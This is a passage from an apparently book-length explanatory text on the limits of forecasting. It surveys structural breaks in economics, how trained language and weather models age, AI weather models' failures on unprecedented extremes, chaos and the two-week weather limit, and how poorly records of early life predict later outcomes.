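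### Structural breaks

The drift theorem excludes sudden jumps, but economies have them. When a law changes, a bank fails or a new technology arrives, relationships that held for decades can stop holding, which economists call a structural break. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) reviews why economic forecasts sometimes turn out far worse than a model's past record suggests. Models can be wrong in many ways, and data are often inaccurate, but Clements and Hendry call unanticipated location shifts the "key culprit". A location shift is a change in the average level of something, such as the growth rate of the economy.

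Location shifts are so damaging because they push every forecast in the same direction. Suppose the bakery's sales become more sensitive to temperature but their average stays the same. The old formula makes larger errors, but they can still average to zero. If the average instead falls from 200 loaves to 150, the old formula forecasts too many loaves every Saturday until the baker changes it.

When the average changes, a crude rule can beat a good formula. While the bakery's true average is 200 loaves, a formula that forecasts 200 has an expected squared error of 400, which is irreducible. Repeating last Saturday's figure has an expected squared error of 800, because that figure was also subject to chance. If the average drops to 150, the formula's error rises to 400 + 50² = 2,900. The crude rule is also badly wrong on the first Saturday after the drop, but its error returns to 800 from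 the second Saturday onwards.

Clements and Hendry analyse more refined rules of this kind, which rely on recent changes instead of long-run averages. They point out that such rules help only after a break has happened, that breaks are usually easier to understand afterwards, and that some are essentially unknowable in advance.

However, they argue that a break depends on the model as well as on the world. If a model contains a term for the change, with the right size and date, the change isn't a break for it. The supermarket's opening wouldn't be a break for a forecaster who had read the planning application and knew how such openings affect bakeries. A superintelligence with wide knowledge should therefore face fewer breaks than a person, at least where similar changes have happened before.

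Developers train time-series foundation models on large collections of number series so that the models can forecast a new series without further training. Jetwiriyanon (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three of them, Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai, on economic data that included structural breaks. The three matched or beat the best existing economic forecasting models. All the models became less accurate during rapid shocks, but the foundation models recovered faster than classical methods. Broad training therefore seems to shorten the loss of accuracy from a break without preventing it.

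### How trained models age

Researchers can watch ageing directly in language models, because developers train them on text up to a cut-off date and people keep using them afterwards. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines three large collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. The topics, grammar and meaning of the text moved further from those of 2013 almost every year. Some of this movement came from how the text was gathered, such as a jump in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more sites.

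To see whether the drift matters, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each year's text and tested it on every other year's text. The models did worst on distant years. Their performance also fell more on text from after the training year than on text from before it, which is a problem because people use models on text newer than the training data.

A model can become much worse at predicting new data if it isn't updated. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news data, the old model's perplexity was up to about 30% higher. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words it would be choosing between at each step.

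But not every decline after the cut-off reflects a changing world. A model may do well on old questions because it saw them in training. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that scores on a set of programming problems fell after the models' cut-off dates, but that the decline disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. If the newer problems had been harder, rewording would have done little to remove the decline. The same study found that eight leading models showed no decline after the cut-off on questions that a language model had written from research papers spanning 26 months.

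Newer material isn't always harder either. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, on material from different years. The models did worse at predicting which other papers a more recent paper cites, but better at answering questions about more recent news.

The patterns in some time series seem to change little over the years. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested time-series models on data recorded after their training. The models clearly beat older methods in some fields but not in others. The largest advantage was in forecasting visits to Wikipedia pages, and it belonged to the model that had trained on years of such visits. Page views in January 2026 still followed the patterns of the previous decade. *Impermanent* (2026) describes a stricter live test that requires each forecast before the outcome exists, which rules out memorized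 answers.

The trade-off between sampling error and stale data also appears in training. Thomas and colleagues trained models either on all the web text up to a given year or on only the latest five years of it. The five-year models were usually better at predicting the next year's web text and medical abstracts, but neither choice was clearly better on scientific preprints. When they classified software flaws using a fixed number of labelled examples, taking the examples only from the latest year raised the next year's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with drawing them from all earlier years.

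A learner would do better still if it could predict where the change is heading. Madaan and colleagues tried this by measuring how a model's settings had changed since earlier versions and moving them further in the same direction. They also tried averaging the settings of several past versions. Across tasks that ranged from summarizing news to classifying satellite images, no method reliably beat using the latest version, and sometimes moving the settings back towards earlier ones worked best. Their models were small, with at most 770 million settings, so a more capable learner might extrapolate better. Frequent retraining avoids much of this ageing, and it gets cheaper as computing does. However, the drift bound applies even to a learner that updates after every sample.

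## Events unlike any in the data

Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date, but it can't supply examples of something that has never happened. Researchers call a case out of distribution if it is unlike those in the model's training data. A flood twice as high as any on record is one example, and such events often do the most damage.

Weather is a good place to study this problem because physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, forecasters can check their predictions within days, and researchers can remove one kind of storm from a model's training data to see whether the model can still predict it. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of motion step by step. Most AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, usually six hours later. They contain no physics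 equations, and they make longer forecasts by using each prediction as the next starting point. The best AI models now match or beat physics-based models on ordinary weather.

Meteorologists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the record. Lin and Emanuel introduced the term to climate science in work on storm surges. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* reports that they thought combining physical knowledge with historical data could make such events foreseeable, while historical data alone could not. They added that a prediction of such an event is useful only if it includes a probability. Events that nobody has conceived of are harder to foresee.

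### Withholding the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues deliberately created gray swans. They trained 25 copies of an AI model called FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the weather data for 1979–2015. They then used these models to forecast the 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, in their data for 2018–2023.

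They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. In these data, a central pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5.

| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, none with a strong cyclone | About as good |
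| All with a Category 3–5 cyclone (also a quarter) | Far too weak |
| Those with a Category 3–5 cyclone in the western Pacific | Much better than with all strong cyclones removed, but usually worse than with full data |
| Those with a Category 3–5 cyclone in the North Atlantic | The same |

The random removal shows that a smaller dataset wasn't the problem. The model trained without strong cyclones could follow a growing storm for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hPa. In its forecasts, the storm's growth then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

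In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, but every forecast from this version kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign that anything was wrong. The usual tests wouldn't have revealed the fault, because this version did as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

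The training data contained plenty of storms from outside the tropics with central pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms grow from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in each. Strong tropical cyclones from other oceans were much more useful to the model. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, its forecasts were about as good as with the full data.

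The experiment tested only one model, and not a recent one. Sun and colleagues expect the same weakness in newer models because they learn in a similar way, but retraining those models from scratch would cost much more.

### Rain in Dubai

A second test came from a real flood in April 2024, when an average of about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours across a 100 km square around Dubai. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm. The leading physics-based model also predicted the event well.

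This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because there are two ways to predict an event beyond the local record. Extrapolation means learning from weaker events in the same place, while translocation means learning from events at least as strong in other places, provided that they work the same way. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain as Dubai's.

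To find out whether GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weather or drawn on similar storms elsewhere (translocation), the researchers edited its training data. They capped rainfall in all similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours, left the Dubai records alone and trained the model further. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the flood dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. The change should have made little difference if GraphCast had been extrapolating from Dubai's records, so its original success had depended on translocation.

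The Dubai study separates regional gray swans, which have been matched by events of the same type elsewhere, from global ones, which are stronger than any such event in the training data. It found no evidence that AI models can predict global gray swans. GraphCast also underpredicted storms within the global record. The five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023 brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, although it had trained on one with 126 mm. Rarity only partly explains these errors, because these models also tend to smooth out small, intense features such as bands of heavy rain.

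### Record heat, cold and wind

Single events can mislead, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested models on thousands of broken records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted every case in 2020 in which a grid cell on land broke its own 1979–2017 record for the month, and found 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. They then compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were mostly better across all weather, but HRES was better on the records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

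Two replies in October 2026 disputed this. Both pointed out that the three AI models give a single forecast and learn by minimizing squared error, which makes them predict the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow is a bell curve centred on 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. The record has about a 16% chance of being broken, and if it is, the forecast will be at least 2 °C too low, or 4 °C too low if the temperature reaches 42 °C. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though no forecaster could have done better. HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible future, which sometimes overshoots.

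Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also scoring cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record, and HRES still scored better. A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one for 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores for heat records were 24% and 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared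 with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

But a simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, so most of them came from correctable bias and overconfidence. The AI ensembles' advantage over the uncorrected physics-based ensemble also depended on the reference data. It became inconsistent when Wessel and colleagues used a different reconstruction of the weather as the truth, and shrank to 7–10% for forecasts three days ahead when they used weather-station readings.

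The other reply, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), compared forecasts for events further beyond the old records. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the level of the heat record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Much of the lead at that higher level came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 cases were that hot, and on those, three of the four AI systems did worse than the physics-based ensemble. For wind, one AI system did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout, and two others lost their advantage in longer-range forecasts.

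These replies weaken the evidence from broken records, but they don't overturn the cyclone experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a globally trained model's data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid. Most such cases are probably regional gray swans, which a model can handle through translocation.

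### Good tracks, weak winds

Cyclone forecasts have also improved since the withholding experiment. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. FGN, the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2, performed best. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the places where the storm went. FGN beat the European Centre's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough matching forecasts to compare, but it still underestimated peak winds.

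A cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, so good track forecasts don't require extrapolation. FourCastNet predicted strong cyclones' tracks well even with none in its training data. Unusual paths are a better test of extrapolation. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall in 2020–2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

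The predicted winds may be too weak partly because of the training data. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which most of these models train, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's winds resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on other data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a related model on global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its predictions of wind strength three days ahead were on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialized American physics-based model. Better records therefore removed much of the weakness, but this doesn't show that the model could predict a cyclone stronger than any in the database.

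### Why mechanism reaches further

A model that encodes a mechanism can go beyond the record because the mechanism holds for strong events as well as weak ones. In a tropical cyclone, above the layer of air that friction slows, the wind approximately obeys

G = V²/r + fV

Here G is the inward force on each kilogram of air from the pressure difference, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude. At 50 km from the centre and 20° north, G must be 0.009 metres per second squared for a wind of 20 metres per second, and 0.034 for a wind of 40.

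Suppose two pattern-learners have records only of storms between these speeds and must predict the wind when G is 0.132. The first looks up the most similar storm on record and predicts 40 metres per second. The second draws a straight line through the two ends of the record and predicts 118, although the line is never wrong by more than 1.6 metres per second within the record. The equation gives 80, a Category 5 wind. The first learner underestimates the wind, much as FourCastNet does when trained without strong cyclones, but the second shows that a pattern-learner can also overestimate it.

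Some intelligences could get past this limit. Weak storms follow the same equation, so careful enough measurements of them would show that the line is wrong. A learner that worked out the equation could then predict storms unlike any it had observed, as physicists have already done. It would still be assuming that no new process sets in at higher speeds, which data from weak storms alone can't confirm.

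Knowing the equations doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Physics-based models approximate everything smaller than a grid cell, which can cause the kind of error that the statistical correction removed. A model that learns patterns doesn't always need the equation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre even when it had trained on all the data, yet that version predicted Category 5 storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues concluded that the other version had failed mainly because it lacked examples, and that imposing the balance might not have helped.

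### Making the missing examples

Giving rare events more weight in training helps only with events already in the data. For other events, researchers can try to create examples. AI models that generate synthetic weather have not yet produced realistic extremes beyond their own training data, so most proposals for creating examples rely on physics.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that combines equations with learned corrections to turn an ordinary hurricane into an extraordinary one. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022 and struck Canada. They wanted a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the United States in 2012. Over 1,000 rounds, a program made small changes to the starting conditions, each time bringing the forecast closer to a deep storm off the US East Coast 48 hours later. The simulated storm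 turned west and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy. The most important changes were to a trough of low pressure in the surrounding atmosphere, which merged with the hurricane.

The method shows that such a storm is possible in the model but not how likely it is. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close to it. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

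Rare-event sampling does supply probabilities. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of summer weather side by side in a simplified physics-based climate model. At intervals, a fast AI model predicted which runs were heading towards a heat wave. The program copied those runs and stopped runs less likely to produce a heat wave, then corrected for the copying when it calculated probabilities. This method accurately estimated heat waves that occur once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary runs gave reliable estimates only for those that occur at least once in about 50 years. For the rarest events, it needed up to 100 times less computation than ordinary simulation.

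On its own, the AI model got the frequencies wrong even for heat waves that occur once a decade. It was useful for ranking the runs, while the simulator's equations produced the extremes. Lancelin and colleagues suggest training AI models on these simulated extremes. Those models would also learn the simulator's errors, though, and the researchers didn't test how well its simplified climate matches the real one.

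### Economies and wars

Economies and wars have no equations as reliable as those of the atmosphere, but some constraints on them hold even in unprecedented conditions. A bank can't pay out more cash than it has or can borrow, and an army can't drive further than its fuel allows. These constraints rule out some outcomes, but they don't determine how depositors or generals will act in a situation none of them has faced before.

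Translocation carries over better. The forecaster who knew how new supermarkets affect bakeries was using it, and so is an economist who applies the history of bank runs abroad to a country that has never had one. However, the cases have to work the same way, as the storms from outside the tropics showed. If two governments owe the same share of national income but one has borrowed in its own currency and the other in dollars, a debt crisis in the second is weak evidence that the first will have one.

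There are also far fewer cases to learn from. Weather records for 1979–2015, taken every six hours, give about 54,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere, while there have been only two world wars. Simulated wars could add more cases, but no war simulator is as trustworthy as the weather simulators meteorologists use, so a model trained on simulated wars might learn mainly the designers' assumptions.

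The hardest events to predict are the social equivalent of global gray swans, such as a nuclear war between great powers. Physicists can predict much about the blasts and the fallout, but no comparable theory predicts what the surviving leaders would decide.

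## Chaos and how far ahead prediction can reach

Even an exact theory may not let us predict far ahead. In some systems, two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes, which physicists call sensitive dependence on initial conditions. A system is chaotic if it behaves this way while following fixed rules and staying within bounds.

One of the simplest examples of chaos starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). The rule involves no chance, so anyone who knows x exactly can calculate every later value. But the sequences that start from 0.3 and 0.300001 have nothing in common after about 20 steps. If the starting numbers differ by a billionth instead of a millionth, this takes about 30 steps, so knowing the start a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

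### How errors grow

A small error in a chaotic system grows exponentially on average. If δ is the initial error, then

error after time t ≈ δ × e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast the error grows. The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ, which is once per step in the example above. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

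If Δ is the error from always predicting the long-run average, then T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no more accurate than that average.

*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) quotes an example from Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who made chaos famous. Suppose the starting temperatures in a weather forecast are wrong by 1 °C and the error doubles every four days. The error is 4 °C after eight days, which is usually tolerable, but 32 °C after twenty. If the forecaster tolerates 4 °C, starting temperatures ten times as accurate extend the forecast from 8 days to about 21, and another tenfold improvement extends it to about 35. Each tenfold improvement adds about 13 days.

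This makes extra data much less valuable. Averaging independent measurements reduces the error in proportion to the square root of their number, so doubling the data lengthens the forecast by only half the error's doubling time, or two days in Lorenz's example. If data doubled every year, as Helbing assumed, the forecast would lengthen by two days a year.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to answer Laplace, who imagined an intellect with exact data. A physical machine has only approximate data, and in a chaotic system approximate starting data doesn't produce an approximately correct long-range forecast.

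### A limit for pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked out what this means for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, form a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. These angles differ by at least d/R, and reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

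L × 2d/R = 5d

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

With a starting error of a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty exceeds a centimetre after three bounces. Measuring a million times more accurately extends the forecast from about three bounces to about 12. Predicting another 12 bounces would require a starting error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, thousands of times smaller than a proton.

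Heninger assumed a flat, frictionless board, perfectly round disks, bounces that lose no energy and an exactly known starting velocity. Each of these makes the ball easier to predict, so Heninger argued that a real machine must be harder. Treating the ball as a point, however, makes it harder to predict, because a real ball has less room to travel between the disks and prediction errors grow more slowly.

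Heninger meant the limit to apply to any intelligence. The ball's motion follows simple geometry, so more thought can't help. The forecaster lacks information about the ball's initial state. According to Heninger, quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, because a more certain position makes the velocity less certain.

This claim is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between precision in position and in velocity would leave the position uncertain by roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, precise enough to predict about 22 bounces on Heninger's board. Predicting that many would also require knowing the shape of every disk just as precisely, so 12 bounces is a generous practical limit. But predicting 24 would be impossible for any intelligence, even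 on this idealised board. A full quantum calculation wouldn't help, because the ball's wave function spreads as fast as the ordinary error grows.

Heninger expects that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precise machinery might beat people at predicting the ball after about eight bounces. Expert players score mostly by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board.

### Where the two-week weather limit came from

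Weather forecasters often give two weeks as the limit for predicting day-to-day weather. The figure comes from a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, which studied in the 1960s whether a costly global observing programme was worthwhile. In its three early computer models of the atmosphere, errors either didn't grow, doubled every ten days or doubled every five days. The committee favoured the five-day doubling time, and its 1966 report put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

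According to *Lorenz's View*, Lorenz later explained that two weeks seemed borderline because a five-day doubling time for forecast errors made one-week forecasts look promising and one-month forecasts almost hopeless. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* therefore calls the limit a hypothesis and compares it to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress in computer chips.

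A doubling time alone doesn't set a fixed limit, because a smaller starting error always buys more time. In 1969 Lorenz proposed something stronger, which Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains with a simple sum. Errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, but errors in its clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies within the clouds double faster still. Suppose a physics-based model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of its grid cells brings in finer details whose errors grow twice as fast, so it adds only half as much time, or 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

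7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

In such a system λ rises as the initial error shrinks, so the simple horizon formula overestimates how far ahead a forecast can reach. Any measurement error, however small, would keep the forecast from extending beyond 14 days. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, and notes that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way. *Lorenz's View* argues that Lorenz's 1969 model can't establish the atmosphere's true limit because it left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms.

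More realistic simulations support a limit of about this length. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a physics-based model from starting states with smaller and smaller errors. Reducing today's typical error to a tenth extended the forecast by about as much as the simple formula predicts. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In the most detailed simulation, which started with a thousandth of today's error, the kinetic energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The differences grew fastest in areas of rain and thunderstorms.

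The exact limit depends on how much error is acceptable. Other simulations have produced limits of about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Current forecasts become useless after about ten days, so a superintelligence with better instruments could probably forecast several days further ahead before reaching the limit.

### Skill at 33 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, one of the AI models that predicted the Dubai flood, and the recorded weather of 2020. For each of 732 start times, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process hundreds of times, gradually extending the comparison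 to 14 days.

The average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and the error in the least successful case fell by 77%. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment to 32 days. The resulting forecasts had statistically detectable skill until day 33 and met a common standard for useful skill until day 27.5.

These were hindcasts that nobody could have made at the time, because choosing each starting state required a record of the following weeks. Similarly, a pinball player can work out where the ball started to within about the width of an atom only after filming 12 bounces, each of which magnifies the difference between possible starting points. When Vonich and Hakim instead added the same average correction to every starting state, the error over 30 days fell by only 1–2%.

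The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather records, so they might have brought the starting state closer to the truth, but they might also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim therefore gave the adjusted states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell most at four days ahead, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data, which may explain part of the gap.

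A second study by the same researchers makes the 33-day result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings for each case. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A large improvement from adjusting the starting state therefore doesn't show that the starting state caused the error.

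They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. On a measure of large-scale pressure patterns, GraphCast's gain from changing only the starting state fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. In another test, they used different model settings for each day of the forecast and reduced the error by 87%, but warned that this might merely fit the details of each case. They had earlier interpreted the 30-day result as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer, but they now doubt that interpretation.

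Selz and Craig also raised the concern that AI models understate how quickly small errors grow. None of the six they tested reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. In some, including Pangu-Weather, every tenfold reduction in the starting error added the same amount of time to the forecast horizon, as if there were no limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted. GraphCast's horizon levelled off at 15 to 17 days, but only because of numerical noise in the computation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models designed to produce ensembles and concluded that they also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

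This matters for the hindcasts because real thunderstorms keep disturbing the weather after a forecast begins. In a model that lacks those disturbances, an adjusted starting state might imitate their later effects, even though no measurement at the start could have revealed them. Vonich and Hakim replied in their first study that their forecasts had followed the real atmosphere, and that large-scale weather may therefore depend less on small disturbances than most meteorologists think. That remains possible, but it has little support, because the adjusted starting states transferred only weakly to Pangu-Weather and because of the results of their second study.

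The missing error growth may even help AI models forecast well. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true one. Its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times as accurate as those of a network trained on everything. They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The version with one-hour steps had more realistic error growth than the version with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2 days instead of 9.3.

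Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models learn the average effect of small-scale processes without simulating each one. A forecaster who can't measure every cloud may do better using that average than simulating the wrong clouds in detail. A superintelligence could use the same method, but such a model doesn't reliably show how far ahead anyone could predict the real atmosphere.

### What stays predictable

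Averages and frequencies can remain predictable long after individual events have become unpredictable. In the example of 4x(1 − x), knowing the starting number to nine decimal places is not enough to predict the value after 1,000 steps. But for almost every starting number, x is below 0.25 in exactly one third of all steps in the long run. A forecaster can therefore give odds of about one in three that x will be below 0.25 at step 1,000.

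Similarly, a farmer can't find out in January whether it will rain on 14 July, but records show how often it rains in July. Like other coarse forecasts, this helps only with decisions, such as how high to build a dam, that don't depend on finer detail.

Within the two-week limit, forecasters can also estimate how predictable the current weather is. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The more the forecasts spread out, the less predictable the weather is. Palmer describes how relief agencies use the resulting probabilities. They send food, water and medicine before a storm arrives if its probability exceeds a threshold they chose in advance.

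Heninger and Johnson describe two situations where even the frequencies are unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the frequencies change unpredictably. If something changes the 4 in the rule to 3.2, for example, x soon alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80 and never falls below 0.25 again. A gambler who still expects it to fall below 0.25 a third of the time will lose steadily. In multistable chaos, the same rules produce different long-run behaviour from different starting points, so a forecaster who doesn't know the starting point precisely enough may not know which frequencies apply.

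Some patterns survive even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed but could not recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

### Brains and societies

It is much less clear how far chaos limits predictions about people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic-scale differences until they change what a person does, or whether some intermediate level of organisation damps them. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable even in principle, which would also make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

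The evidence for chaos is weaker still for whole societies. Meteorologists can measure error growth by running a trusted model twice from nearly identical states, but economists have no comparable model of a society and can't rerun history. Failed forecasts don't prove chaos either, because unmeasured causes and structural breaks also make forecasts fail. Some social processes clearly damp small differences. If a delivery is late, a shop orders from another supplier, and a week later its shelves look the same as if the delivery had arrived on time.

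Even so, chaos in the weather limits some social forecasts. A frost in Brazil can destroy part of the coffee crop and raise prices around the world. Nobody can predict the night of a frost eight months ahead, so nobody can predict the date of that price rise either, even if the coffee market itself isn't chaotic.

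## Why individual lives are hard to predict

Sociologists can test how well records of people's early lives predict what happens to them later. They give researchers the records, withhold some of the outcomes, and compare the researchers' predictions with what happened. Several large studies have done this, and most of the predictions were poor.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In the best-known test, held in 2017, 160 teams tried to predict the lives of American teenagers and their families (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The data came from a study of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviews, tests and home visits between birth and age nine had produced 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

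The teams had to predict six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

Salganik and colleagues scored predictions by R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller, since √0.8 is about 0.89.

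A much simpler model, with only four variables, did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also failed on the same families, mostly those far from the average, such as families whose children had unusually high or low grades. The choice of method therefore probably doesn't explain the errors. But all the teams had the same variables, so they might all have lacked the same crucial information. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that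 either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables.

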